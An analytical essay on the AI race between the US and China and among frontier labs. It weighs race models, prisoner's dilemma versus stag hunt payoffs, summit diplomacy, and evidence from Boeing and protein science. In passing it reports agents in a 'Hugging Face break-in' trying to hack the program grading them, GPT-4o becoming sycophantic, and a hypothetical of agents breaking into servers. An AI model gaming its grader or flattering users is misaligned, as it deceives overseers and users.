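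People disagree about how much distillation helps. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official as saying Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese development call it one factor among several. Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique.

How much Chinese companies depend on copying American models through distillation affects whether America can slow down without falling behind. Trump fears that a pause would let China catch up. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, they could catch up during a pause, but they would then have little left to copy and would find it harder to go ahead. If they can make most of the progress themselves, Trump's fear is better founded. Washington's account of distillation therefore weakens its argument against slowing down.

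On 16 October China proposed export controls of its own, covering 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies could still offer foreigners online access to a restricted model, but would need permission to install it abroad. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. The draft is milder than the American chip rules.

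Rendall and colleagues worry that a country might attack its rival's data centres if it believed the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, though they think nuclear weapons make this unlikely for now. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The original model leaves out these risks because the only disaster it considers is one caused by the winner's AI.

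### What have the two governments agreed?

The clearest agreement on AI between the United States and China came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was only a statement, with no inspections, but it required little trust because neither government gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war.

Talks about AI itself have moved more slowly. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no further official talks on AI until after Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a dialogue. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first meeting was in September.

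On 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi called for safeguards during the same visit (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes this as one of several useful steps at a summit without major breakthroughs. The White House said a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

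An incident channel could be valuable if, for example, an American company's agents broke into Chinese servers and Beijing had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. It would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

In September, Beijing dismissed the American companies' calls to slow down as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and his plan brought in authoritarian governments only at the last step. To Beijing, this could easily look like a plan to protect America's lead. In Stafford and Trager's model, a follower gives up the race in return for a share of the leader's knowledge, and neither Amodei nor Washington has offered China anything like that.

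Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation.

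Trump's position fits the race models less well than the company leaders' positions do. Teams in a dangerous race should welcome a limit that binds everyone, as Altman and Amodei say they do. A government that rejects even a mutual limit probably thinks the danger is small, or thinks it can win and would rather keep its lead. If it thinks the danger is small, the disagreement is about facts, and a better agreement with China would not settle it.

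## Do other explanations fit the record better?

AI companies have shortened tests, dropped promises and rushed products to market, but so have companies that never expected to win a decisive prize. Such behavior therefore supports the race models only where simpler explanations can't account for it.

### Is it ordinary product competition?

In the early 2010s, under heavy financial pressure to match a new airliner, the Airbus A320neo, the aircraft maker Boeing decided to update its 737, a design from the 1960s. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the hurry that followed. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from testing the aircraft's electronics and considered cutting 11,000 more from flight-test support and simulator work. It let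 new flight software act on a single sensor's reading, although an employee had asked in 2015 whether that made the software vulnerable. Faulty readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which also blames mistaken assumptions about pilots and weak government oversight. It is unclear whether the lost hours of testing would have revealed the fault. Still, the prospect of losing orders was enough to make Boeing hurry, even though it had no hope of winning the airliner business permanently. Boeing also faced a regulator and the threat of lawsuits, which Askell and colleagues consider the most plausible reason established industries avoid a race to the bottom.

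Evidence from biology is better measured, because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, gives every entry objective quality scores. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that the most promising structures attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to publish first, which suggests that competition was the cause. Improving the poor structures would have cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

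These scientists were not competing for a decisive prize either. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, had already found that a team beaten to a discovery was only 2.6% less likely to publish its work. But a small prize can still make people rush when carelessness does the winner little harm. A scientist loses little by submitting a sloppy structure, whereas a team in the original race model loses everything if its AI causes a disaster.

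A company that only wants sales should hurry before launches, but one racing for a decisive prize because it expects AI to build its own successors should hurry just as much to use its newest model in its own research, even if no customer sees that model.

Up to 2025, product competition explains the record at least as well as the race models do. The clearest cases of rushed or overruled checks, at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, all came before a launch, and in its "code red" OpenAI prioritized a chatbot over autonomous agents. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Anthropic now treats waiting 14 days before using a new model in its own research as a real sacrifice, which makes sense only if early internal use is valuable.

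### Do customers pay for safety?

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. This could work if customers prefer safe products, or if the same work makes a model both safer and better.

Training a model to follow instructions is the best example of safety work that also helps sell the product. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers had people rank answers from versions of GPT-3, then trained the model to give the kind of answer people preferred. The new version, InstructGPT, made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when it had to rely on a text it had been given. People also preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of an ordinary GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

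This is hard to reconcile with the original model, in which any increase in safety lowers a team's score. Brundage was right to doubt that assumption, at least for this kind of safety. But making a model more useful can also make it less safe. User feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. An agent that never gives up on a task is also useful, but Amodei writes that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to hack the program that was grading them.

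Some evidence suggests that business customers reward safety. In 2024, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked 600 American IT decision-makers why they moved to a new model. Security and safety came first with 46%, just ahead of price with 44% and performance with 42%. However, survey answers are weaker evidence than purchases, and most respondents probably took "security and safety" to mean avoiding leaked data and embarrassing mistakes.

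A customer who gives a model 10,000 tasks a week will soon notice if its error rate falls from 2% to 1%. The customer will almost certainly not notice if the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls by the same amount, because three years would probably pass without one in either case. Askell and colleagues also point out that a company can lose only what it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost far more.

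Customer demand for safety may help to explain why companies built filters and adopted safety frameworks, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and named competition as a reason. Amodei also wants an industry-wide agreement on speed, which companies wouldn't need if customers paid for every precaution.

### Do the fastest developers simply worry less?

A developer who thinks a disaster is very unlikely has little reason to go slowly, even without a competitor. From the outside, this developer looks much like one who is racing.

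The table compares what leaders say about the risk with what their companies do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, collects statements by the heads of Western AI companies and records who signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The last column gives the Future of Life Institute's latest safety grades.

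| Leader | Stated risk of disaster | Signed the 2023 statement | Company's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10% or more | Yes | C+ |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "not zero" | Yes | C |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "probably non-negligible" | Yes | C |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No figure given | No | D+ |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10% or more | No | F |

Four of the five fit the idea that people who worry more are more careful. Musk doesn't, since he gives one of the highest estimates and his company has the lowest grade. His distrust of the people running rival companies explains this better than a lack of concern about AI. But five people are a very small sample, and signing a statement requires no sacrifice.

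OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in is better evidence that beliefs matter, although political pressure had also grown. Its rivals were as close as ever, but Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Beliefs alone don't explain why the insiders who described OpenAI's hurried tests of o3 named its competitors. Beliefs fit Trump's resistance to mutual limits better.

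### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios calls the companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected than if both did. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the version that supporters of a race between countries have in mind. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

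*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that this leaves out the chance of disaster. In its model, two sides decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. If both do, each has an even chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9. Each side's average payoff then depends on how likely the winner's AI is to cause a disaster.

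| Risk of disaster | Neither builds | Only this side builds | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 |
| 20% for each AI, if the loser's can also cause a disaster | 0 | −1.00 | −3.24 | −2.60 |

At a 5% risk this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is worse than stopping if the rival stops, but still better if the rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. An agreement to stop could then hold without punishments if each side could see that the other had stopped. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D the harm from a disaster, which is 10% with these payoffs.

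Some people go further and argue that anyone who thinks a disaster is likely should stop building AI, even if the rival continues. In the essay's basic model, that is true only if disaster is certain. A side that stops does nothing to make its rival's AI safer, so it may as well try to win. The argument is much stronger if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, because stopping then removes one of the two dangers. If the two risks are independent, stopping is the better choice at any risk above about 11%, even when the rival keeps building.

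In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find conditions in which two countries would each pause regardless of what the other does. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing none. If a catastrophe is bad enough, both pause. If it is less bad and the countries are nearly level, both race. In an intermediate case, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

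Much of this criticism applies to the slogan more than to the original race model, which was not simply a prisoner's dilemma. In that model, the payoffs in the table amount to an enmity of 0.2, because losing is 2 points worse than winning and a disaster is 10 points worse. Two teams with that enmity, µ = 1 and no information about capabilities would both take complete precautions. However, the original model does not include the choice of not building AI at all.

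The game in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also changed with the risk. Without setbacks, two players who never played safe would have earned more than two who always did, so safety was better for the pair only if the maximum risk was above about 13%. The group with a 10% risk was therefore not in a social dilemma, since its members would have earned more if none of them had played safe.

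Amodei's and Musk's estimates are high enough for a stag hunt if they think a disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. If a company counts only its own money, and the most it can lose is about as much as it could win, its estimate would have to reach 50%. One commenter on the essay noted that an executive who hopes AI will cure ageing may value winning very highly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a country's own racing makes its rivals more likely to race. The best test of which game the companies are playing would be to give each of them proof that the others had stopped, which nobody has been able to do. In a stag hunt they would all stay stopped, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would start again.

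### Can anyone test the race models?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety and that researchers need to establish its effects in each setting. That is difficult when they cannot observe a model's main inputs.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* implies that an observer can't tell from speed alone whether labs are competing fiercely or just think the danger is small. Even if outsiders knew exactly how much computing power each lab spent on making AI more capable, they could work out only the product of the prize's importance and the strength of the contest for it. A prize half as important in a contest twice as strong would produce the same speed. So would a weaker contest between labs that worried less about catastrophe. If they thought racing at full speed carried a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, a contest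 about an eighth as strong would be enough to explain the same behaviour.

At low levels of risk, the model also fails to produce the behaviour it was built to explain. If full speed carries less than about a 12% risk, three labs in the model never settle on spending half their computing power on capability research, however strong the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although the researchers were not asked about a full-speed takeoff.

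Even the value of slowing down depends on how much labs would learn about safety in the extra time, which no one has measured. If they learned nothing, slower progress would increase the danger, because people would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In that case, a rule that bound every lab and was meant to reduce the danger would not slow them down.

Other models are hard to prove wrong. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies may either race or pace across a middle range of risk, so either outcome fits their model. In one of their examples, a leader facing a rival that will never slow down gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up. The leader's decision depends on that 1.5% difference, which is far too small to measure in a real company. Tan also disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether greater danger slows companies down.

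A good test needs what Hill and Stein had: an objective measure of quality, projects with different amounts of competition, and a group of scientists who cared less about being first. Researchers studying the AI race have no comparable measure of safety and only about six frontier developers to compare, none of them indifferent to its rivals. A government project that put safety first could provide a partial comparison group.

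### Which claims went beyond common sense?

People can suspect without a model that competition makes people hurry and that bitter rivals take more risks. The models are most useful when their results contradict such intuitions.

Armstrong and colleagues' least obvious claims were that knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous and that an extra team can sometimes make it safer. In later models, safer technology can lead rivals to take more risks, a trailing rival can be more dangerous than an equal one, and labs would slow down if they published every discovery immediately.

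The evidence on information is mixed, and the evidence that followers take more risks is weak. The other claims remain almost untested. No group of frontier developers has published all its discoveries immediately, and nobody has found a way to compare the same AI race with and without one of its teams.
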